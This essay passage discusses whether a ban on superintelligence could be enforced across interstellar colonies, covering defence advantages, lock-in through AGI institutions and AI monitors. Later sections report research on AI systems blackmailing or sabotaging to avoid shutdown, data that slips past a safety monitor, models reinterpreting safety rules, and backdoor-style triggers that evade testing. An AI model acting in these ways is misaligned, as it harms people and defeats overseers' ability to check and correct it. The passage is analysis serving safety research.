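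Branwen also describes the defender's advantages. Planets offer deep shelters and oceans that can absorb waste heat, and a network of telescopes with one very large laser should beat any plausible fleet. But an asteroid could carry its own laser and armour, and the attack could succeed even if the asteroid lost every exchange of fire, as long as it survived until impact. Branwen calls the outcome unclear and says he isn't optimistic.

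His argument about blame is stronger, and it depends on the number of colonies. If Earth had only one colony, at Proxima, the survivors of an attack would have one obvious suspect outside their own system. With thousands of colonies, some unknown to others, an attacker could hope to remain anonymous.

The attacker would face uncertainty as well. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), whose title refers to mutually assured destruction, argues that a completely effective first strike will always be far more complicated than a force that can retaliate. The attacker needs up-to-date knowledge of every hidden weapon because the defender can retaliate with only a few. Other powers might also be watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a paper on games in which hidden civilisations decide whether to destroy one another, discusses an attacker who must be sure that no undetected third party will retaliate.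 News of the attack would spread at the speed of light, and the attacker might wait centuries to learn who had seen it.

*MAD with Aliens?* adds that an attacker would have a reason to strike only at a civilisation whose present or future abilities it feared, and that such a victim would be able to retaliate. This doesn't hold for a young colony, because people at home might fear what it would become in fifty years while it still had nothing to strike back with. As in the early Cold War situation that Branwen describes, the stronger side would be tempted to attack before the colony grew.

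### What would decide the contest

Much depends on whether defenders can see a projectile in time. Branwen and Millidge both suggest that attackers would make it dark, and Millidge adds that they would also keep it cold. But a very fast projectile can't stay completely cold, because it runs into interstellar gas. Near the Sun, this gas contains roughly one atom in every ten cubic centimetres, enough to heat each square metre of the projectile's front with around ten kilowatts at 0.9 of light speed. The resulting glow would still be extremely faint at the distances where an early warning would be useful.

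Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, describe another way to detect fast objects. An object moving very close to the speed of light would scatter the weak microwave radiation left over from the early universe, producing a recognisable pattern that might be visible from far away. At 0.9 of light speed the effect would be tiny, so a careful attacker might choose a lower speed, but the defender would then have more warning if it saw the launch.

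The launch may be the easiest part to see. If the attackers pushed the projectile with a laser, some of the light would pass around it and continue towards the target. Earth would then get nearly the full warning time shown in the table, if somebody was watching Proxima. Attackers could avoid this by launching in another direction and turning later, but turning at such speeds would take an enormous amount of fuel.

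A defender's safety depends as much on where it lives as on its telescopes. Planets and vast structures around stars may be the cheapest places to live and compute, but they are also the easiest to hit. If mobile habitats cost only a little more, a cautious civilisation could make itself very hard to destroy. If they cost ten times as much, most people would probably stay on planets and hope for peace. Humanity lives on one planet, so it has none of the protection that Millidge's defender has.

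The greatest uncertainty is how strong an attacker could become before anyone opposed it. Finnveden puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50 per cent, though he isn't very confident. He also doubts that self-replicating probes could end a galactic civilisation. An advanced society could watch for dangerous machines and destroy them while they were still weak. This works best where the society already has telescopes and weapons nearby. In an empty star system, the machines might grow undisturbed for years.

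A hostile superintelligence might also grow much faster than Binder's economy. If its industry at Proxima began with one gigawatt and doubled every month, it could have a laser as bright as sunlight at Earth in 27 months. Light from the start of that growth and the laser beam would each take 4.2 years to reach Earth, so people there would have just over two years between the first visible sign and the attack. In that time they would have to recognise the sign, agree on what it meant and build their defences.

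## If defence wins, is enforcement unnecessary or impossible?

The telescopes, lasers and scattered habitats that could protect a law-abiding colony from a hostile AI would protect the AI just as well. If defending a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering one, Earth would have little chance of shutting down a forbidden superintelligence at Proxima Centauri, which would have little chance of conquering Earth either.

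The outcome also depends on how soon enforcers act. In the table, "early" means before the project's point of no return. Acting early between stars usually requires enforcers who are already nearby, because help from Earth would take years to arrive.

| Situation | Who is in danger | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence favoured, caught early | Mainly the colony's own people | Shut the project down with a small force, before the colony has built its defences |
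| Defence favoured, caught late | The colony's own people and any minds the AI creates | Warn others, cut off trade and try to stop ships from leaving, but not conquer |
| Attack favoured, caught early | Every colony within range | Shut down or destroy the project, with a strong temptation to strike on mere suspicion |
| Attack favoured, caught late | Every colony within range, including the enforcer's | Strike first and hope to destroy every weapon, or threaten revenge |

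Outsiders need enforcement most where attack has the advantage, and there it remains possible, though very dangerous. Where defence has the advantage, they need it less, but they permanently lose the chance to enforce limits if they don't act early. Vacuum decay would be an exception, because no defence works against it.

The size of the advantage matters too, though Stone finds it hard to estimate. Suppose an attacker needs *k* times the defender's resources. If *k* is 10, no colony could conquer an equal, but a coalition of a dozen could, so the law could still be enforced. If *k* is a million, the coalition would need more than a million members.

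It would also need members willing to fight. Forethought doubts that neighbours would volunteer, because punishing an aggressor takes resources that each of them would rather use to strengthen its own defences. Stone considers having colonies jointly enforce a limit on how much any one of them may own, but expects a few to decide that the limit is foolish and pool their resources. A single enforcer exempt from the limit could be more reliable, but it would have to own more than *k* times as much as any colony, and Stone worries that it might become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself.

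### How long a colony can still be stopped

A rough calculation shows how a defensive advantage shortens the time available. Let *P* be the colony's power supply when the violation begins and *F* the power that enforcers can bring to bear at the site, with power standing in for military strength generally. The colony becomes too strong to dislodge after *n* doublings of its industry, where

*n = log₂(F / kP)*

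Suppose the colony starts with one gigawatt and the enforcers can bring 20 terawatts, as much as humanity now uses. The last two columns use Binder's range for an automated economy.

| Advantage of defence (*k*) | Doublings until secure | If industry doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 14 | 14 years | 29 years |
| 10 | 11 | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 years | 9 years |
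| 1,000,000 | none | secure from the start | secure from the start |

Ships travelling from Earth at half light speed would reach Proxima 12.7 years after the violation began. If defence had a tenfold advantage, they would arrive in time to stop only the slower-growing colony, and if it had a thousandfold advantage, they would arrive too late to stop either colony.

In practice *k* wouldn't stay constant. A new colony, with its few fixed settlements, has almost no defensive advantage. It gains one by spreading out, hiding factories and building habitats that can move. Enforcers would therefore have to watch how widely a colony was scattering its industry as well as how fast it grew. Stone's first essay suggested that the advantage might also disappear later, once a civilisation used the whole energy output of its star. If so, a colony would be secure only after it had spread out and before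 it reached that stage.

A colony's head start makes the enforcers' problem worse. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone examines a race to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Machines mine asteroids to make collectors, which then power more mining. By Stone's estimate, a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, and one who started five years late about 150 times as much. Stone was writing about rivals around the Sun, but enforcers who waited 4.2 years for news from Proxima before they began to arm would also have to invest about 80 times as much. They could avoid this by arming beforehand, but that might frighten colonies that had done nothing wrong.

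These figures depend on the growth rate, which commenters on the essay disputed. One suggested that industry in space might double every month. Another compared today's research on building things in space to a medieval blacksmith's shop, and the industry that would be needed to a gigafactory.

The earliest settlers might be easier to stop than later ones, because their ships would be slow. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would take 424 years to reach Proxima. Enforcers travelling at half light speed could leave 415 years after it and still arrive first. Stone proposes that the enforcers invite the settlers to join a common system of government, but admits that the idea has "bad vibes".

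### The first settlers might keep what they claim

If nobody can dislodge a colony, ownership of each star may be settled only once. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which answers the objection that the effects of present actions fade over very long periods. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently but whose effects last for much of civilisation's future and predictably make it better or worse.

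On Earth, conquest has repeatedly changed who holds territory. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space settlement might end this pattern if star systems are much easier to hold than to take, and remain so after civilisation has invented nearly everything it ever will. The owners could then keep their stars indefinitely, and might live indefinitely too. They could still sell stars or give them away, but who ended up with them would depend heavily on who owned them first.

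MacAskill considers three ways to make the first allocation:

- **First claim.** Whoever has the most power when settlement begins gets the most stars, and keeps that power.
- **Auction.** The richest bidders of the time turn their wealth into a permanent share of the universe.
- **Agreed procedure.** The result may be fairer, but an error in the procedure could last as long as the allocation.

An auction or an agreement needs more enforcement than a first claim. If a group bought a star and found squatters there, the squatters would have the defensive advantage. The buyer's title would be worth something only if others had stopped the squatters from leaving home. *On owning galaxies* rejects the expectation that property rights will survive advanced AI. One reply accepts that their survival isn't obvious, but defends considering it as one of many possible scenarios. First claims don't depend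 on whether property rights survive, because a colony that can defend itself doesn't need a court to recognise its ownership.

The argument applies to limits on AI as well as to property. If an agreement gave each group its stars unconditionally, the others could later persuade a group to ban superintelligence, but they couldn't compel it to. Any binding condition would have to be part of the first allocation, with some means of enforcing it already in place.

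MacAskill expects the decision to come surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate its own development. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that such an acceleration begins within ten years.

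A reader of that summary asked whether natural selection would continue among immortal rulers and AI institutions with conflicting values, leaving the future as unsettled as the course of evolution. Strong defence would limit one kind of selection, because rulers couldn't take one another's stars. But MacAskill's conclusion requires defence to keep its advantage for an extremely long time, and nobody can yet show that it would.

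### A reason to race

If whoever reaches a star first owns it forever, small differences in speed become valuable. Accelerating a kilogram to 0.99 of light speed takes nearly five times as much energy as accelerating it to 0.9, and gets it to a star 100 light-years away ten years sooner. Reaching 0.999 takes three and a half times as much energy as reaching 0.99 and saves less than one more year, but even that might seem worth the energy to settlers in a race. Forethought warns that such a race could waste much of what the settlers are racing for, and that it would favour "locust" values, those of groups that only want to acquire and consume.

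The race would begin well before the first launch. *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources in the solar system and become permanently richer than everyone else, perhaps increasing its energy supply a billionfold. A superintelligence would help its owner do this, so a ban on superintelligence would be hardest to maintain just when those resources came within reach.

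Plan A's designers recognise the problem in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, the scenario that describes their proposal. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, they expect people to compete for advantage during the most dangerous years of AI development, instead of cooperating to reduce the risk, if they think bargaining power will decide who gets what. The essay objects that the scenario itself comes close to letting bargaining power decide, because it lets people sell their claims to space. The rich would buy the claims of the poor, much as a few Russians gained control of state companies after ordinary citizens had sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply.

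The essay suggests making the shares impossible to sell, or allocating space in stages. The supplement mentions distributing 10 per cent of the resources now, another 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. A commenter on Forethought's essay suggests increasing each party's resources tenfold at a time and checking for failures before each new step. Staging would reduce the reward for being first and let people correct mistakes. But someone would have to keep settlers out of the unallocated regions, and if defence is strong, anyone who got in could stay.

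### Safe from conquest, with no way to stop a horror

In an August 2025 comment on Stone's first essay, Aviel Parrack explained why a universe safe from conquest might still need strong government. Parrack had long disliked the idea of strong government for fear of tyranny, and took comfort in thinking that a peaceful group could hide its people in many places between the stars, where no aggressor would bother to hunt them all down. Parrack now thinks survival isn't enough, and distinguishes three cases.

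Competition between civilisations threatens their existence if attack wins. They survive if defence wins, but the same defences protect a colony that tortures its inhabitants. Others might send ships to fight a just war against it and find that they could do nothing. Everyone could safely settle space without a common authority only if good societies reliably outcompeted bad ones. Parrack hopes that goodness has some advantage but doubts that it is large enough.

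The doubt arises because competition rewards expansion. A society that spends part of its resources on art or its members' welfare has less left for expansion, so a group that puts everything into expansion will settle more stars. Limits on AI could be a similar handicap if a colony with an unrestrained superintelligence could build better ships.

Even a slight handicap would matter. If two groups spread out from Earth, one at 50 per cent of the speed of light and the other at 45 per cent, the slower group would reach stars 10,000 light-years away about 2,200 years after the faster one and find them all occupied. But strong defence would also protect whatever the slower group had already settled. Parrack's worry about competition is therefore mostly about who gets the empty stars, and it would matter much less once none were left, though the worry about suffering would remain.

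### What secure independence is worth

The same security would also protect people who deserve it. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who sees in space a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Persecuted minorities have often fled to places that their rulers couldn't easily reach, and a colony that no one could conquer would be safer than any of those refuges. MacAskill fears that a world dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might never have to hear an opposing view. Independent colonies would preserve other ways of life, and perhaps moral ideas that a single government would have suppressed.

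They would also protect civilisation from its own mistakes. If every colony took instructions from one centre, a bad instruction could ruin them all. Stone considers using such a centre to keep colonies alike, but calls it a dangerous single point of failure.

But a colony founded as a refuge can trap the people born there. In another comment on Stone's first essay, Toby Ord favours a compromise in which all settlements would share a constitution that forbids attacking one another, preparing advanced weapons for such attacks, and improperly seizing territory. Colonies could otherwise differ as much as they liked. As Ord describes it, the constitution deals with what colonies do to each other, so it would not prohibit Parrack's torture colony unless the drafters added a rule about suffering.

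### When would intervention be justified?

Once conquest uses more resources than it could gain, nobody would invade a colony for profit, and a breach of the rules would seldom justify an invasion. If a colony broke a ban on superintelligence and the AI turned out to be harmless, a war would cause the kind of destruction that the ban was meant to prevent. There would also be little reason to invade a colony that had claimed too many stars, because retaking them would probably use up more than they were worth.

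Almost any sacrifice would be justified to stop preparations to trigger something like vacuum decay, but the intervention would have to come before the trigger, because no punishment afterwards could help.

Extreme suffering inside one colony is the hardest case. Outsiders would be safe, so their only reason to act would be moral. They couldn't rely on the inhabitants to ask for help because, as MacAskill points out, a future dictator could design subjects who sincerely approve of the regime. Since a colony may be easier to destroy than to capture, a war of rescue might kill the people it was meant to save.

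Outsiders could also refuse to trade with the colony, try to intercept its ships before they founded new settlements, or pay it to stop. Payment might take far fewer resources than war, but it would give other colonies a reason to threaten cruelty and would require some way to check that the suffering had ended.

If all of that failed, the suffering could endanger everyone else, because someone might destroy the galaxy out of mercy. Stone considers mercy the most likely motive for destroying the galaxy, and accepts that in some situations destroying it might be the better outcome. Stone therefore concludes that a government able to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes would also have to prevent suffering on that scale.

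## Could AI institutions keep the same rules for millions of years?

A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years to cross the galaxy. If settlers spread at that speed and took a ban on superintelligence with them, the last colonies would be enforcing a million-year-old rule. Enforcers in each colony could act without waiting for instructions from Earth, but that helps only if they still enforce the original ban. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so we have no record of rules lasting nearly that long.

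Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that institutions made of AI systems could manage it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence, so such an institution could in principle uphold a ban on superintelligence without breaking it. They make three claims about a world that has AGI:

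- People could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AI institutions that pursue those values competently until something outside stops them.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

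These claims are about what is feasible. Finnveden and his co-authors don't predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they think some versions would be catastrophic.

### Why machines might outlast governments

States have fallen to invaders, rebels, successors with different ideas and technologies that favoured different values. AI officials would remove some of these causes, because they don't age and, if loyal, wouldn't join a coup. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. But ageing may matter less than one would expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators didn't age.

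Natural disasters are a greater danger to people than to machines. Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of such a disaster within a million years. But asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the sky with dust, and nuclear-powered computers could keep working through several dark years. The Sun will probably swallow the Earth in seven or eight billion years, but the institution could have moved to other stars by then.

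Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their arguments about storage and protection from disasters and rebels are solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AI systems the intended values and keep those values from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that an institution could stay stable on Earth for a few million years, because it could do so by halting growth and technological progress altogether. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

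The third claim assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. A world government could have that on one planet, but response times between stars are too long for a single government to dominate every colony. Each colony would therefore need its own dominant institution from the day it was founded.

### MacAskill's constitution

William MacAskill turns the argument into a procedure in the Forethought essay that also discusses who would keep the stars. He imagines a single country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants a constitution to hold indefinitely. It would take four steps:

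1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country, or every police and military machine could obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning was in dispute.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AIs in daily service, which learn and change, still have their original goals.

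MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

Two countries could use the same procedure to bind themselves to a treaty without a world government, if each could verify that all the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its weights. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar arrangement in which groups with conflicting values jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and arm those systems to uphold it. The groups would then not have to trust each other's promises.

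Earth and a group of settlers could also make such a treaty. The best time to verify it would be before departure, when both sides could examine the same machines. After that, only AIs or people on site could check whether the settlers had retrained the AI.

The founders also wouldn't need to get everything right at once. An institution might start out stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last a few centuries. A colony can rely less on this gradual approach, because its founders at home can only advise it on what they learn later.

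### Copying without errors

Engineers understand storage better than any other part of MacAskill's procedure. Cosmic rays and ageing hardware occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Error correction stores information redundantly so that the computer can detect and repair such errors. In the simplest method, the computer keeps several copies of every bit and regularly resets all of them to the majority value.

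Suppose it keeps five copies and takes a vote once a day, and each copy has a chance *p* of one in a million of flipping on any given day. The vote goes wrong only if at least three copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about

*10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷ per bit per day*

An AI with about 600 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up roughly 10¹³ bits. A million years has about 365 million days, so the expected number of errors is

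*10¹³ × 3.65 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁷ ≈ 36,500*

More copies reduce the number very quickly.

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that spoil a vote | Chance per bit per day | Expected errors in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | every bit flips about 365 times |
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 11 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 36,500 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.13 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0000005 |

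With nine copies, the expected number of errors is below one in a million. Even the 36,500 errors with five copies would affect only one bit in 270 million.

Ordinary computer memory is far more reliable than this. Finnveden used its error rate, which is about 67,000 times lower, in a similar calculation for a reader of the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*. He asked how to keep a petabyte, 800 times as much data, for a billion years. With a single copy, any given bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of never flipping. Three copies would still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but five would give a 99.99 per cent chance of having none.

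To guard against earthquakes and careless technicians, Finnveden added backups at five sites. If each site had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day and the institution replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site was working at all times over a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites would take 25 times the original storage.

Another reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave 24/25 of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the top decision-makers, would need so much protection. He added that random errors might also weaken a civilisation, as cancer weakens a body, by splitting it into factions that a united enemy could conquer. Better error-correcting codes also achieve the same reliability as simple repetition with much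 less extra storage.

The institution has to avoid errors in computing as well as in storing data. It can run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra work grows only slightly faster than the calculation, so this remains practical even for very long calculations.

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hit the computer holding all nine copies would destroy them together. Suppose that each day there is a one-in-a-billion chance that something spoils every copy at once, such as a fault in the program that counts the votes. Over a million years, the chance of losing the data would be about 31 per cent, and keeping 900 copies instead of nine would not reduce it if they all used the same program.

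Storing copies around different stars protects them against almost any local accident, but copies that far apart can't be compared every day to correct errors by majority vote. Each colony would need a complete set and could use the other colonies' sets as backups. A colony that lost its set would have to wait years for a replacement. Someone would also have to keep supplying electricity and new hardware. Finnveden's calculation doesn't apply to a disk left untouched in a vault, because the material would decay.

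### A perfect copy of the wrong values

Error correction preserves whatever the founders put in. If the original AI had misunderstood the constitution, every colony would inherit the misunderstanding, and the reloaded original would approve of successors that shared it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that institutions of this kind need only a relatively easy version of alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The AI wouldn't have to be much more capable than a human. It wouldn't have to compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban such AI. It also wouldn't have to share its makers' values exactly, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. They think this version could probably be solved with enough time and money.

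The point about competition is weaker in space, where a group that used slow, thoroughly tested AI might lose the race for empty stars.

Researchers have not solved even this easier version. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models. It reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

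An experiment at Anthropic shows how this can happen. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional tests in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown. Training an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

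But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A set of examples with one twenty-eighth as much text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well on the test and better on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone.

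The founders of a colony could test their AI only in situations they could imagine, and nearly everything it met over the next million years would be something they hadn't foreseen. A perfect score on their tests would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than later models. An older model behaved worse even when the only change was that the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

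Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether models merely memorise a constitution. Models that remembered it better also behaved better, which suggests that they had absorbed some of its content. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed themselves. MacAskill's last step relies on the original AI's judgement, so it would matter which of these beliefs guided its decisions.

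The economics paper *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) studies the same problem in general terms. In its model, a principal trains an agent in some situations, and the agent adjusts its preferences to fit the training and then acts on them everywhere else. Good behaviour can therefore spread to untrained situations. But if the agent's bias could take any form, training helps only in the situations where it takes place. The founders would need to know something about how their AI's values could go wrong before they could expect training to help in new situations.

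These results are compatible with *AGI and Lock-in*, which concerns what people could do given enough time. One reader thought the paper conflicted with the common fear that nobody will manage to align AI. Finnveden replied that pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky tend to accept that alignment is possible in principle, and doubt only that anyone will achieve it before dangerous systems exist. Kutasov and colleagues also made substantial progress within about a year. A civilisation might know how to align an AI reliably if it waited a few centuries before launching its first ships, but might not if it launched as soon as it could build them.

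### Checking the successors

An AI in daily service has to learn, and new information can change its values even when it processes that information correctly, just as experience can change a person's. Error correction can't prevent this, because the hardware hasn't made an error. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AGI. If so, designers couldn't preserve an AI's goals by keeping them in a separate file that learning never touched.

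Finnveden and his co-authors therefore want to limit the power of any AI that has learned a lot. The institution would often reset most of its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. An AI that needed years of experience, such as a researcher, would work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on the subject, and these copies would have to approve each new design. The institution could also test the loyalty of copies in simulated crises. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that repeated resetting and testing might be cruel if AIs turn out to have feelings, but it leaves this problem open.

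Tests can't cover every situation, so a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that it would recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Its supervisors would have to examine its internal workings to catch it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for the work could eventually develop AGI transparent enough for this.

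In 2026 it was becoming harder to monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is responding with methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It has also moved away from trying to explain fully how models work, towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Founders who wanted a guarantee that an AI institution would keep the same rules for a million years would need something much closer to a full explanation.

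An AI's training data is also hard to check. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude wrote training data that passed a safety monitor but made a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded only after many deliberate attempts, so the result is better evidence of what a saboteur could do than of what would happen by accident, but over a million years a colony would have to expect some saboteurs.

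### New cases

A constitution could forbid any training run above a fixed amount of computation, but better algorithms would soon make that limit useless. A rule that described the danger in words would last longer, but someone would have to interpret it. For example, the scope of a ban on AI far more capable than humans would depend on who counts as human. If settlers altered their own brains, as Daniel Deudney expects, the ban might allow more capable AI with every generation.

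Finnveden and his co-authors accept that text alone can't settle such questions. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of modern technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. The institution would instead preserve minds that understood the purpose of each rule. These could be digital copies of human brains, if such copies become possible, or AIs that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

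A mind reloaded from storage would know nothing about the intervening half a million years. Somebody would have to brief it, and a biased briefing could bias its ruling. The proposed remedy is to reload many copies, give each the facts in a different order and let them compare conclusions. Suppose nine judges each decided one case in a hundred wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong in only about one case in 80 million. But copies of one AI would share its blind spots, and in cases affected by those, nine judges would be no more reliable than one.

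Two AIs can draw different lessons from the same examples. In a small experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) gave two copies of a model documents explaining certain preferences about cheese. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies identically on the preferences themselves, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable items in art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

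The same researchers found that some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful acts. One model that had learned only bare rules did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced the figure to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 per cent. Anyone writing a constitution for distant colonies would therefore do well to explain its rules, although these tests covered situations far closer to the model's training than any the colonies would face.

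An institution's AIs could also reason their way into a mistake. One critic of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, whose AIs find a seemingly strong argument that a new design would produce it twice as efficiently. The argument persuades them because of a flaw in the way they all think, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Every copy would accept the argument, so a vote among them wouldn't prevent the mistake.

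Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that kept thinking about its values might not reach the right answers, though it could ask many different people and AIs to review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that cared about being right would usually succeed. A civilisation that feared any change could limit most AIs to narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and forbid them all to do philosophy, though he called this a bad idea.

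The critic doubted that anyone could separate technology from philosophy so neatly, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The critic also thought feasibility mattered less than what would be lost. If the only way to keep a civilisation's values stable destroyed 99 per cent of what its future could be worth, few people would want it. A ban on superintelligence needs much less stability, because it could fix one question and leave most others open, as long as the arguments about those never weakened the ban.

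### Colonies that interpret the rules differently

*AGI and Lock-in* holds that lock-in could survive settlement of the whole galaxy, even though distant colonies couldn't consult one another. If every expedition set out with stable values, each colony could keep those values. Colonies that met later might have developed different methods, but they could settle their differences by a procedure they had all preserved from the start.

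When the values are complicated, Finnveden and his co-authors prefer a single central body to interpret the rules, because separate interpreters might gradually disagree and end up in conflict. Light-speed delay limits how distant a colony such a body could serve. Colonies around a few neighbouring stars could send it their hardest cases and wait a decade or so for a ruling, but a colony on the far side of the galaxy would have to decide for itself.

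If a single violation could endanger everyone, colonies that interpret the ban for themselves must be extremely reliable. Suppose 1,000 colonies had to keep the ban for a million years. For a 99 per cent chance that none of them ever reinterpreted it to allow what it forbids, each colony's risk would have to stay below about one in 100 billion per year. Nine independent judges who decided one doubtful case a year by majority vote, and were each right 99 per cent of the time, would exceed that limit about a thousandfold. Fifteen would meet it, but only if their errors were independent, which those of copies of one AI would not be. Using several AIs of different designs would make their mistakes less alike, but the founders would then have to align each design separately.

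The founders might also have been wrong. A ban on superintelligence could turn out to be too weak, or could forbid something that later proved safe and valuable. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that good institutions might be stable against everything except changes they endorse, such as a democratic vote. But distant colonies would keep enforcing the old rule for tens of thousands of years before an amendment passed on Earth reached them. If they accepted amendments, whoever controlled Earth at the time, including a corrupt government, could loosen the ban everywhere the signal reached. Refusing all amendments would prevent this, but then nobody could correct the founders' mistakes.

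## Could monitors sent with the settlers stop a forbidden project?

Enforcers who travel with the settlers don't have to wait for news from Earth. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Jordan Stone's warning about interstellar travel in a one-sentence comment on Stone's first essay. He predicted that people would find some way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors along to force settlers to obey them. Lukas Finnveden cited the idea as one reason for his optimism.

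An AI monitor is an AI system stationed in a colony to detect and stop forbidden activity there. Forethought gives the fullest account of how one might work, expanding on a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligence called a "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The nightwatchman would let no probe leave the new colony without a copy of itself, so monitors would spread as fast as settlers did.

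Monitors on the spot could respond to a violation in little more than the time needed to notice it and decide what to do. A monitor might even stop settlers who had brought a forbidden system with them.

### What a monitor has to see and stop

To enforce a limit on AI, a monitor would need to know where the colony's chips were, how much power they drew and what they were computing. It would also have to watch any factory that could make more chips, and any receiver that could pick up a finished model's weights by radio. Forethought thinks a monitor that also guarded against superweapons might have to watch every large industrial facility in the star system.

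Random checks could spare the monitor from inspecting every calculation. Suppose each chip keeps a tamper-proof log of its work, divided into segments, and the monitor reruns one segment in a hundred to find out what the chip was really doing. If settlers hid a forbidden training run in 1,000 segments, the chance that the monitor would pick none of them is

*0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004*

or about one in 23,000. If they needed only 100 segments, because they had received a nearly finished model, the chance would be 37 per cent. The checks would also reveal nothing about chips that the monitor didn't know existed, so it would have to be strictest about chip factories and incoming models.

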